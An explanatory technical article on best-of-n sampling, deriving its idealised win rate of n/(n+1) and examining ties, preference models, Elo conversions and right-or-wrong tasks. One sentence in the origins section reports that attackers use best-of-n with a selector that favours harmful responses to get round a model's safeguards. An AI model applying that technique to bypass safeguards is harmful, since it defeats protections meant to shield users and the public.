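# Win rates of best-of-n sampling under idealised preference models

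## What does it mean for the best of n responses to win?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. The user gives the model the same question n times, scores the responses and keeps the one with the highest score. n may be 2 or several hundred. The method requires only samples from the model, so it works even when the user has no access to the model's internals. The drawback is that the model must generate n responses for each one the user keeps.

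Researchers usually express the gain from best-of-n sampling as a win rate, how often the selected response beats some other response to the same prompt. Under idealised assumptions, the win rate is exactly n/(n+1), or 80% for the best of four. Real win rates can be much lower, depending on what "best" and "beats" mean and who decides.

### One prompt, four responses

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and let n be 4. The model writes four responses, each from scratch and without sight of the others. A scoring program gives each one a number:

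| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A: "The sky reflects the colour of the sea." | 0.3 |
| B: "Air scatters blue light more than red light." | 2.9 |
| C: "Air scatters short wavelengths most, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky." | 3.6 |
| D: "Blue is the colour of oxygen." | −0.8 |

C has the highest score, so the user sees only C. To test C, the experimenter draws a fifth response, E, from the same model, and a judge chooses between C and E. Comparing C with A, B or D would be a poor test because C was selected for outscoring them. The experimenter repeats this many times, drawing four new responses and a new fifth one in each round. The win rate for this prompt is the share of rounds that the selected response wins, and published figures are averages over many prompts.

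The *base policy*, written π, is the model that generates the n responses, and π(y) is the probability that it produces response y. Many papers call it the reference policy. The *selector* picks one of the n responses. It is often a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human comparisons to output a score, or a second language model instructed to grade. The *opponent* is the response on the other side of the comparison (E in the example), and the *judge* decides between the two. One program can serve as both selector and judge, but the roles are distinct. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them in its notation, with one function that scores the candidates and a separate outcome, such as task success or a user's click, that measures whether the choice was good.

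Write P(y ≻ y') for the probability that the judge prefers y to y'. The two directions add up to one: P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. Then

win rate = the average of P(y ≻ y'), where y comes from best-of-n and y' from the opponent.

A tie counts as half a win. At n = 1, both responses come from the same source, so the win rate is 1/2 by symmetry, whatever the judge prefers.

### Origin and present use

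In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried best-of-n as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs earn more reward. They sampled n summaries of a Reddit post, with n between 8 and 512, and took the one that a reward model scored highest. They then sent some of these winners to human labellers, whose comparisons helped train the next reward model.

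A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a model that answers questions by browsing the web, with n set to 4, 16 or 64. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model reached only 58%.

Best-of-n remains common. Schweisthal and colleagues have in mind companies that rent a model through an interface and cannot change its weights, such as a car manufacturer that wants an in-car assistant to suit its own drivers. Other developers use best-of-n to make training data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study the widespread practice of training reward models on pairs that contain the best of N candidates and a rejected one. In a related method, developers generate several candidates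 and fine-tune the model on the best ones; *BrowserAgent* (2025) extends this to a model that operates a web browser.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes further uses of best-of-n. Researchers train models to imitate its output, so that they need to draw only one sample instead of n. They also use it as a baseline when they study how far extra computation when a model answers can replace extra training. Attackers use it to get round a model's safeguards, with a selector that favours harmful responses.

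### Why win rates and not average reward

The average of the selector's scores is an obvious but problematic measure of success, because nobody observes the reward of a poem or a piece of advice. People instead compare responses. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that comparisons determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation, so any change to the scores that preserves their order fits the comparisons equally well.

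Suppose every response from a steady model has reward 0, while an erratic model's responses have reward 10 with probability 40% and −3 otherwise. The erratic model has the higher average reward, 2.2. If we change the 10 to a 4, its average drops to −0.2 and the steady model has the higher average. Every comparison still comes out the same, because 4 beats 0 and 0 beats −3, so the erratic model's win rate against the steady one is 40% in both cases. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons which set of rewards is right.

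Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, likewise require that any measure of a selector's quality stay the same when all the scores are multiplied by ten. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would still pick the same response. They also doubt that a true numerical reward exists when the only evidence for it is comparisons.

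Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a theorem supporting win rates, based on two requirements for any evaluation. First, for a fixed prompt, response y and opponent y', the evaluation must increase with the probability that y wins. Second, a model that behaves like model 1 on half of its responses and like model 2 on the other half must get the average of their two scores, and the same rule must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. The only evaluations that meet both requirements are averages of h(P(y ≻ y')) for some increasing function h. The ordinary win rate is the case h(p) = p.

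The theorem does not determine which h to use. When every comparison has a certain outcome, h takes only two values, so any finite h ranks models exactly as the win rate does. With a noisy judge, the ranking can depend on the choice of h.

The dispute does not arise for tasks with right and wrong answers. If best-of-n is right with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the win rate is 1/2 + (p − q)/2, so it carries the same information as average accuracy. Sriraman and Block note this equivalence for rewards that take only two values. For other tasks, the win rate has the drawback that it does not measure how much better a response is, so a response that is slightly better than its opponent every time scores 100%.

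### Four kinds of preference

How high a win rate can get depends on the structure of the judge's preferences. Three responses are enough to show the main possibilities. Each entry in the tables below is the probability that the row response beats the column response, with 1/2 for a response against a copy of itself.

The simplest judge has a *strict ranking*, here a above b above c, and applies it without error.

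| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

These preferences are deterministic, so comparing the same two different responses always produces the same winner. They are also transitive, so if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c.

Human judges are less reliable. The labellers hired by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 72% of the time when comparing the same two summaries. If all pairs were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, the better summary would win about 83% of its comparisons. Agreement between the researchers themselves fell to about 65% when both summaries were high-temperature (more random) samples from one trained model. A test of best-of-n against its own base policy also compares two samples from one model, so its pairs may well be hard to judge too.

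The standard model of a *ranking judged with noise* is due to Bradley and Terry, and it works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Each response has a reward r(y), and

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))).

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the rewards. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a very large lead makes winning almost certain, so the strict ranking is the limit of this model as the gaps grow. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if a beats b with probability 0.6 and b beats c with probability 0.7, then a must beat c with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5).

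| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.778 |
| **b** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **c** | 0.222 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The Bradley–Terry formula, if it holds, partly justifies using average reward. Win frequencies then determine the gaps between rewards as well as their order, and the difference between two models' average rewards equals the average log-odds of a win, which is one of the measures that Zhang and Ranganath's theorem allows. But large gaps are hard to measure. To tell a reward of 10 from a reward of 4 in the earlier example, an experimenter would have to notice that the response loses to the steady model once in about 22,000 comparisons rather than once in 56. Sriraman and Block cite results showing that the number of comparisons needed to learn such a reward grows exponentially with its largest value.

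A higher average reward doesn't guarantee more wins either. With the rewards at 10 and −3, the erratic model is 2.2 points ahead on average, but a Bradley–Terry judge prefers it to the steady model only 43% of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that maximising the reward can conflict with maximising the chance of winning, even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly.

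Drop transitivity and keep certainty, and the result is *certain but cyclic* preferences, as in the children's game:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **scissors** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

No reward function can reproduce this table, since it would have to score paper above rock, rock above scissors and scissors above paper. "Best" is also undefined when a selector draws one of each, because every response loses to another. The selector then needs a further rule to choose one.

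An *arbitrary preference function* may be noisy and cyclic at once. Munos and colleagues, who read P(y ≻ y') as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y, describe a population of three equally common types. Each type has a firm opinion about a single pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Averaged over the population, this gives:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
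| **a** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **b** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **c** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

So a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, but this table can arise even if nobody in the population does. Three people with the consistent rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b produce the same numbers by majority. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

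An arbitrary function can violate the Bradley–Terry formula even without a cycle. If a beat c with probability 0.65 in the earlier table, the responses would still be ordered a, b, c, but the probabilities would not fit the formula. For 100 responses, an arbitrary function has 4,950 free parameters, one for each pair, while Bradley–Terry has 99.

### What the basic result assumes

The value n/(n+1) belongs to the first of these tables, and it rests on four idealisations.

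The idealised model assumes that the selector and the judge follow the same strict ranking of responses. When they don't, the win rate can be much lower. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, a reward model selected the responses and people judged them. The best of 64 won 68% of the time, compared with the ideal 64/65, or 98.5%. Errors in the reward model and noise in the human judgements both lower the win rate, but the 68% alone is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

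The analysis assumes that there are no ties. Beirami and colleagues assume that every response has a different reward, and Gui and colleagues also assume that no single response has appreciable probability, so the model almost never repeats itself. This is nearly true for a long essay but plainly false for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

The n draws are independent, as when the same prompt is sent to the same model in n separate requests. Asking for ten different answers in a single request does not produce independent draws, because the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones.

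The opponent is one more independent draw from the base policy, but many evaluations use a different opponent. Sriraman and Block mention benchmarks in the style of AlpacaEval, where the opponent is a fixed strong model such as GPT-4. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), the opponent is a response that people had already preferred. Against that opponent, a random response from the base policy wins 47.0% of the time instead of 1/2, and the best of 128 responses under a Bradley–Terry reward model wins 64.0%.

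## Why does the best of n samples win n/(n+1) of the time?

If the selector and the judge share one strict ranking, and the base policy never produces the same response twice, the win rate follows from a counting argument that is not specific to language models.

### Proof by symmetry

We draw n+1 independent responses from the base policy, give the first n to the selector, and use the last one as the opponent. If there are no ties, exactly one of the n+1 responses is the best.

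Each of them is equally likely to be that one. The probability of drawing a particular list of texts is the product π(y₁) × π(y₂) × … × π(yₙ₊₁), which stays the same when two texts swap places, so no position in the list has an advantage. The opponent is therefore the best of all with probability 1/(n+1), and in that case it beats whatever the selector returns. In every other case the best response is among the selector's n. The selector returns it, and it beats the opponent. So

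win rate = 1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1).

For n = 2, a small table can list all six orderings of the candidates, A and B, and the opponent, E. Each ordering has probability 1/6.

| Best to worst | Selector returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | A | win |
| A, E, B | A | win |
| B, A, E | B | win |
| B, E, A | B | win |
| E, A, B | A | loss |
| E, B, A | B | loss |

For n = 2, the selected response wins four times out of six, or 2/3. Beirami and colleagues give the same intuition, that best-of-n has n chances to the opponent's one. They also prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate when the model has finitely many possible responses.

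The probability that all four candidates lose is 1/5. Each has an even chance of beating the opponent, but their results are not independent because they all face the same one. If that opponent is excellent, all four probably lose. Multiplying their individual chances of losing gives (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or a win rate of about 94%, which would be right if each candidate faced its own opponent.

The proof only requires the n+1 responses to be interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. They don't have to be independent. For example, the win rate is still exactly n/(n+1) if an experimenter draws the n+1 responses at random, without replacement, from a pool of 100 different responses.

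Interchangeability fails when the candidates share something that the opponent lacks. Suppose the software gives the model either good or bad instructions, with equal probability, and every response written under the good ones beats every response written under the bad ones. If a single choice covers the candidates and the opponent, the best of four still wins 80% of the time. If the four candidates share one choice and the opponent gets a separate one, the win rate falls to 65%. The two choices match half the time, and the best of four wins 80% of those rounds. In the other rounds, the side with the good instructions always wins, and each side is equally likely to have them, so the best of four wins 50%.

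### Proof by percentiles

The second proof uses a little calculus and gives more information. A response's percentile is the share of base-policy responses that it beats, so the worst response is at 0, the median at 0.5 and the best at 1.

Responses with percentiles below t make up the worst fraction t of the model's output, so a random draw is one of them with probability t. A draw's percentile is therefore uniform on [0, 1] for any model and prompt. Beirami and colleagues use this fact in reverse, treating sampling from the model as equivalent to picking a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and taking the response at that percentile.

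The best of n draws has a percentile below t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. By the definition of a percentile, a response at u beats a fresh draw with probability u. The win rate is thus the winner's average percentile:

win rate = ∫₀¹ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n ∫₀¹ uⁿ du = n/(n+1).

Gui and colleagues prove their theorem on the win rate of best-of-n from a more general formula. The formula applies to any policy that multiplies the base policy's probabilities by an increasing function f of the percentile and then rescales them to add up to one. The win rate of such a policy is ∫u·f(u)du / ∫f(u)du, and best-of-n is the case f(u) = n·uⁿ⁻¹.

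This function gives the factor by which selection changes the probability of each response. For n = 4 it is 4u³, so the very best responses become four times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as likely. The probability stays the same at about the 63rd percentile.

The density also shows how much the winner's percentile varies between rounds. The best of four has an average percentile of 0.8, but in one round out of sixteen all four draws are below the median, and in 34% of rounds the winner is in the top tenth. The win rate of 80% is an average over all rounds. A particular response may have a much higher or lower chance of beating a fresh draw, and you can't tell which from the ranking of the four candidates.

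The symmetry argument also gives the win rate when a selector returns a response other than the best. The opponent is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the combined ranking, so the j-th best of n candidates beats it with probability (n+1−j)/(n+1). With four candidates, the best wins 80% of the time, the second best 60%, the third best 40% and the worst 20%. The four rates average 50% because picking a candidate at random is equivalent to taking a single sample.

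### Why every model gets the same number

Both proofs use only the order of the responses, not the content of the prompt, the skill of the model or how much better one response is than the next. Any strict ranking gives the percentiles of the model's responses the same uniform distribution. The ranking can differ from prompt to prompt. Gui and colleagues point out that since the win rate is n/(n+1) on each prompt, it is also n/(n+1) on average over any set of prompts.

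For the same reason, we can't tell anything from this number about how good the selected responses are. Two models could both produce responses with an average quality of 5 on some measurable scale. The first model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The second model's follow an exponential distribution, so most are mediocre and a few are superb.

| | Win rate | Average quality, even spread | Average quality, exponential |
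|---|---|---|---|
| **Single sample** | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **Best of 4** | 80% | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| **Best of 64** | 98.5% | 9.8 | 23.7 |

Going from 4 samples to 64 adds less than 2 points for the first model and more than 13 for the second, yet both models have the same win rate at each n. A high win rate also doesn't mean that the winner is good. If a model can only give wrong explanations of why the sky is blue, its best of 64 is still wrong, but it wins 98.5% of its comparisons.

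Gui and colleagues accept that the win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale. Relatedly, Sriraman and Block prove that even a reward model that orders nearly all pairs of typical responses correctly does not guarantee a high average true reward, since a few rare responses may account for much of that average.

The result holds even for meaningless rankings. Suppose a program assigns every possible text a fixed random number. If it selects the best of four responses and then judges that response against a fresh sample, the selected response wins 80% of the time. A high win rate under the reward model that did the selecting is therefore no evidence that the reward model tracks quality. Such a test can only check the other assumptions. If the measured rate clearly differs from n/(n+1), there must be ties, the draws are not interchangeable, or the scoring is inconsistent.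 How large the difference must be depends on the size of the test. With 1,000 prompts and one round on each, the standard error for n = 4 is about 1.3 percentage points.

### Diminishing returns

The win rate rises quickly at first and then very slowly.

| n | Win rate | Loss rate | Gain from one more sample (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 50% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 2/3 = 66.7% | 33.3% | 8.3 |
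| 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 8/9 = 88.9% | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 16/17 = 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.33 |
| 64 | 64/65 = 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.02 |

The last column is the difference between two neighbouring win rates:

(n+1)/(n+2) − n/(n+1) = 1/((n+1)(n+2)).

The symmetry argument gives the same expression. An extra candidate turns a loss into a win only when the opponent beats all the earlier candidates and the new candidate beats the opponent. This means that, among the n+2 responses, the new candidate ranks first and the opponent second. The new candidate ranks first with probability 1/(n+2), and given that, the opponent ranks second with probability 1/(n+1).

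The loss rate, 1/(n+1), is easier to plan with than the win rate. Halving it takes 2n+1 samples instead of n, since 1/(2n+2) is half of 1/(n+1). With 4 samples the loss rate is 20%, and reducing it to 10% takes 9 samples, to 5% takes 19, and to 1% takes 99.

The loss rate also appears in the statistical theory of records, where a record is an observation that exceeds every earlier one. The opponent wins exactly when it sets a record as draw number n+1. Records quickly become rare. A person who reads 64 responses in the order the model writes them will see a new best only 4.7 times on average, counting the first response, because the chances of a record add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7.

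### Best-of-n against best-of-m

The opponent may use best-of-n sampling too. Let one side take the best of n draws and the other the best of m, all from the same base policy. The best of the n+m responses is equally likely to be any of them, and the side that holds it wins. So

P(best-of-n beats best-of-m) = n/(n+m).

The earlier result is the case m = 1. With m = 2, the formula gives the chance that the selected response beats two fresh draws. For the best of four, this is 4/6, or 66.7%. Squaring the 80% win rate against one draw would give 64%, which is too low because a response that has beaten one draw is probably good and so more likely to beat the next.

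The formula n/(n+m) is a Bradley–Terry model in which best-of-n has strength n, or equivalently reward log n. The odds of best-of-n beating best-of-m are n to m, and odds multiply along a chain. For example, best-of-8 beats best-of-4 and best-of-4 beats best-of-2 at odds of 2 to 1 each, so best-of-8 beats best-of-2 at 4 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model describes noisy comparisons, but the judge here makes no errors, and the randomness comes from the sampling. The judge always compares the same two responses the same way, but each policy produces a different response every time.

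Not every policy fits the pattern. Worst-of-2, which returns the worse of two draws, beats a single draw 1/3 of the time. That would give it a strength of 1/2 and, by the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1/5 chance of beating best-of-2. Its actual chance is 1/6, because both of its draws must outrank both of best-of-2's draws, and this happens in only one of the six equally likely ways to split four ranked responses evenly between the two policies.

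### Conversion to Elo points

In the Elo system, a chess player who leads by D rating points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Setting this equal to n/(n+m) gives

D = 400 · log₁₀(n/m).

Best-of-n therefore leads the base policy by 400·log₁₀(n) Elo points, or about 120 points at n = 2, 241 at n = 4, 400 at n = 10 and 722 at n = 64. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also uses the fact that Elo ratings are proportional to the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength.

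On this scale, every doubling of n adds 120 points. Going from 64 samples to 128 raises the win rate against the base policy only from 98.5% to 99.2%, because the win rate is already close to 100%. In a direct comparison, though, best-of-128 beats best-of-64 two times out of three, the same rate at which best-of-2 beats a single draw.

A measured win rate p against the base policy can also be converted into an equivalent n, p/(1−p). WebGPT's best of 64 won 68% of the time with human judges, which gives an equivalent n of only 2.1. A fractional n is valid because Beirami and colleagues extend the best-of-n distribution to every real n of at least 1, although they note that it is not immediately clear how to sample from it.

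The same formula appears in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), in which Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex. A program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the time. Jones compared this result with a toy model, equivalent to best-of-n against best-of-m, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power and the highest number wins.

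The fit was close but not exact, with tenfold compute worth about 500 Elo points in Hex, compared with 400 in the toy model. Playing strength in Hex therefore grew roughly as compute to the power of 1.25. Neumann and Gros found similar power laws for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). These programs do not play by drawing random numbers, so the resemblance supports the toy model as a description of their results but is little evidence of how they choose their moves. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* applies the idea to AI agents that work on tasks, with task length in place of the opponent's strength.

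### Two rounds of best-of-2

Suppose a developer draws two responses and keeps the better one, does the same with two new responses, and then keeps the better of the two winners. With a strict ranking, the result is the best of all four. The winner of each pair has a percentile below t with probability t², so both winners are below t with probability (t²)² = t⁴, which is the distribution for best-of-4. By the same calculation, best-of-a applied to the outputs of best-of-b is best-of-ab, and k rounds of best-of-2 equal best-of-2ᵏ.

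The equality also applies to training in stages. If a developer trains a model to imitate best-of-2 perfectly and then applies best-of-2 to the new model, the output has the same distribution as best-of-4 from the original. Each stage beats the one before it 2/3 of the time, or at odds of 2 to 1. The odds multiply across the two stages, so the final output beats the original model at odds of 4 to 1 and loses 1/5 of the time. Multiplying the two loss rates of 1/3 would give 1/9, which is too low.

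## What changes when responses repeat or tie?

A model asked for the capital of France five times will probably answer "Paris" every time. The best of the first four answers then ties with the fifth, so the win rate for this prompt is about 50%, rather than the 80% it would be without ties.

Different texts can also tie if the scoring is coarse, as when unit tests give a program only a pass or a fail. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. Two responses to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons, and for 99% of prompts at least two of the four candidates shared the top score. Responses can lack variety even when prompts are open-ended. *NoveltyBench* (2025) found a lack of diversity in all twenty language models it tested.

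### The distribution of the selected response

Beirami and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, a, b and c, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The best of two draws is a only if both draws are a, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. The probability that neither draw is c is 0.9² = 0.81, so the best is b with probability 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72. The best is c with the remaining probability of 0.19.

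The same subtraction works for any finite set of responses. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base policy is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws are no better than y but not all of them are strictly worse, so its probability is

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula with a separate factor for repeated draws. Two draws contain 0.2 copies of c on average, but best-of-2 returns c with probability 0.19, because it returns only one response even when both draws are c.

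If several texts share a score, the formula gives the probability that the selector returns a text from that group. The tie-breaking rule determines which one. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) breaks ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical. The tie-breaking rule does not affect the win rate as long as the judge uses the same scores as the selector.

To get the win rate, let w(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from the base policy, counting a tie as half a win. Since y beats every worse response, w(y) = (F(y) + F⁻(y))/2.

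| Response | Base policy | Best of two | w(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The win rate is the average of w(y) over the responses that best-of-n returns:

win rate = Σ π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) · w(y) = 0.09 × 0.15 + 0.72 × 0.60 + 0.19 × 0.95 = 0.626.

Beirami and colleagues print the values of w as 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which do not follow from their definition. With those values, the base policy would beat itself 63.5% of the time, whereas the values in the table give exactly 50%.

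### Why n/(n+1) becomes an upper bound

With a strict ranking and no repeats, the best of two would win 66.7% of the time instead of 62.6%. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove by algebra that the win rate is at most n/(n+1). Their formulas also give the exact shortfall from that bound. The counting argument for strict rankings extends to ties and gives the shortfall in terms of the number of responses that tie for the top score, a form that is not in their paper.

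Suppose we draw n+1 responses and use the last as the opponent. If K of the n+1 responses share the top score, the opponent is one of those K with probability K/(n+1).

If K = 1, the win rate is n/(n+1), as under a strict ranking. If K = 2, the opponent is twice as likely to have the top score, but the result is then a tie, which costs only half a win. The two effects cancel and the win rate is still n/(n+1). For K of 3 or more, the win rate is 1 − K/(2(n+1)), which is lower. Therefore

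shortfall = (average of K − 2, counted as 0 when K = 1) / (2(n+1)).

Ties reduce the win rate only when three or more responses tie for the top. For n = 2, both samples and the response they are compared with must be equal, and the win rate falls by one sixth of the probability that this happens. In the example, the reduction is (0.3³ + 0.6³ + 0.1³)/6 = 0.041, which lowers the win rate from 66.7% to 62.6%.

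Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, derive the same upper bound differently. Every way of breaking the ties produces a strict ranking, for which best-of-n gets n/(n+1). Giving tied responses their average rank instead can lower the expected rank of the best one but never raise it. They also measured the effect on pools of 960 responses per prompt. The rewards were stored at low precision, so on average only 6–40% of the values in a pool were distinct. Even so, for n of 80 or more the result was at most about 0.001 below n/(n+1). Most of those ties probably had no effect because they were too low in the ranking to include the best of 80 responses.

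### How large is the shortfall?

Often we don't know the full distribution of responses. Beirami and colleagues give a bound, their Theorem 5.4, that needs only one number, the probability that two independent draws are the same response:

shortfall ≤ (n−1)/2 · Σ π(y)².

If no response has a probability above δ, the sum is at most δ, so the shortfall is at most (n−1)δ/2. Gui and colleagues' exact result for a model that never repeats a response is therefore a good approximation when nδ is small.

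Best-of-n always wins at least half the time against its base policy, so the bound is informative only if the sum, which is the probability that two draws coincide, is below 1/(n+1). For n = 64, this threshold is about 1.5%. In the three-response example, two draws coincide 46% of the time, and the lower bound on the win rate for best-of-two is 43.7%, below the 50% we already know.

Even an informative bound can be very loose. Suppose that a model has ten equally likely responses, all of different quality. For the best of four, the bound allows a shortfall of 15 percentage points, but the actual win rate is 79.7%, only 0.3 points below 80%. The bound is based on matching pairs, and it takes a matching triple to reduce the win rate. Counting triples gives a tighter bound for small nδ, which is also not in their paper:

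shortfall ≤ n(n−1)/12 · Σ π(y)³.

The bound holds because K − 2 is never more than the number of triples among the K top responses. There are (n+1)n(n−1)/6 triples of draws, and each consists of three equal responses with probability Σ π(y)³. Multiplying these gives the expected number of equal triples, and dividing that by 2(n+1) gives the bound. It is exact for n = 2, and for the ten equally likely responses it limits the shortfall to one point.

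When different texts can share a score, both bounds must use the probabilities of the scores, not the texts. For example, a model might never write the same program twice, so each program has a tiny probability. But if half of its programs pass the tests, the relevant δ is 1/2.

The shortfall also has a minimum, which depends on the probability ε of the top response. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the top response. The opponent is the same response with probability ε, and each such tie counts as half a win. The win rate therefore approaches 1 − ε/2 instead of 1, and the shortfall approaches ε/2. In the three-response example, the win rate cannot exceed 95%, however many samples are drawn.

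For finite n, Beirami and colleagues' Theorem 5.6 gives

shortfall ≥ n/(n+1) · (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ⁺¹) − (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)(1 − ε/2).

This bound is useful when nε is large enough that the n draws very probably include the top response. In the example, it guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.02 percentage points at n = 2, where the true shortfall is 4.1, and at least 3.47 points at n = 64, where the true shortfall is 3.50.

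### Right-or-wrong answers

Suppose each response is right with probability p, and the selector can recognise a right response. Best-of-n then fails only if all n responses are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. Researchers who test models on programming problems call this probability pass@n. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) defines it as the chance that at least one sampled program passes all the unit tests.

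For right-or-wrong tasks, the win rate is one half plus half the difference in accuracy, so

win rate = 1/2 + (pass@n − p)/2 = 1 − p/2 − (1−p)ⁿ/2.

| p | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 51.5% | 56.9% | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 54.5% | 62.2% | 85.7% | 94.9% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55% |
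| No ties | 66.7% | 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 100% |

If each sample is right with probability p = 1/2, the best of two wins 62.5% of the time against a single sample, and the win rate never exceeds 75% however many samples we draw. With many samples, the selected answer is almost always right, but the single sample is also right half the time, and then the two tie. The win rate is low on easy questions because a single sample is usually right already. On hard questions the limit is high, but getting close to it takes many samples.

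For each n, the win rate is highest at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.5 for n = 2 and about 0.37 for n = 4. On a right-or-wrong task, the win rate for the best of four therefore cannot exceed 73.6%.

Under a strict ranking, every prompt has the same win rate, but here it depends on p, so average accuracy does not determine the win rate on a set of prompts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its win rate approaches 75% as n grows. If it always answers half of the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong, its accuracy is also 50%, but its win rate is 50% for every n.

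An experimenter can estimate the win rate from one set of samples per question. Suppose 3 out of 10 programs pass. Substituting 0.3 for p gives a pass@2 of 1 − 0.7² = 51%, but this method underestimates pass@2 on average. The standard unbiased method, which *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses, calculates the chance that two programs picked from these ten without replacement both fail. That chance is (7 × 6)/(10 × 9) = 46.7%, so the estimated pass@2 is 53.3%. The estimated win rate for the best of two is then 1/2 + (0.533 − 0.3)/2 = 61.7%.

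A run of failures does not prove a question is impossible. According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), zero successes in 8,192 samples are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.037%. At that rate, the best of 8,192 samples would be right 95% of the time and win 97.5% of its comparisons.

### How to count a tie

The upper bound depends on counting a tie as half a win. *CoArena* (2026), on rating AI agents from pairwise comparisons, calls this the standard approximation, and Sriraman and Block also use it. But *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. Sessa and colleagues train their model on F(y), the share of base-policy responses that are no better than y, which counts ties as full wins.

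For a right-or-wrong task with p = 1/2, the conventions give very different win rates:

| Treatment of ties | Single sample | Best of two | Relation to n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full win for the selected response | 75% | 87.5% | never below |
| Half a win | 50% | 62.5% | never above |
| No win | 25% | 37.5% | never above |
| Left out of the count | 50% | 75% | never below |

If ties count as full wins, the selected response loses only when the opponent alone has the top score. This happens with probability at most 1/(n+1), so the win rate is at least n/(n+1).

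If ties are left out, n/(n + 1) is a lower bound on the win rate of best-of-n against a single response. If one of the n + 1 responses alone has the top score, best-of-n is n times as likely to win as to lose. If several share the top score, best-of-n may win or tie but can't lose. Overall, it is therefore at least n times as likely to win as to lose.

A win rate above n/(n+1) may therefore result from counting ties as full wins or leaving them out, rather than from an unusually good selector. The first and third rows of the table differ by the probability of a tie, here 50 percentage points, so a published win rate is hard to interpret without the tie rate and the convention for counting ties.

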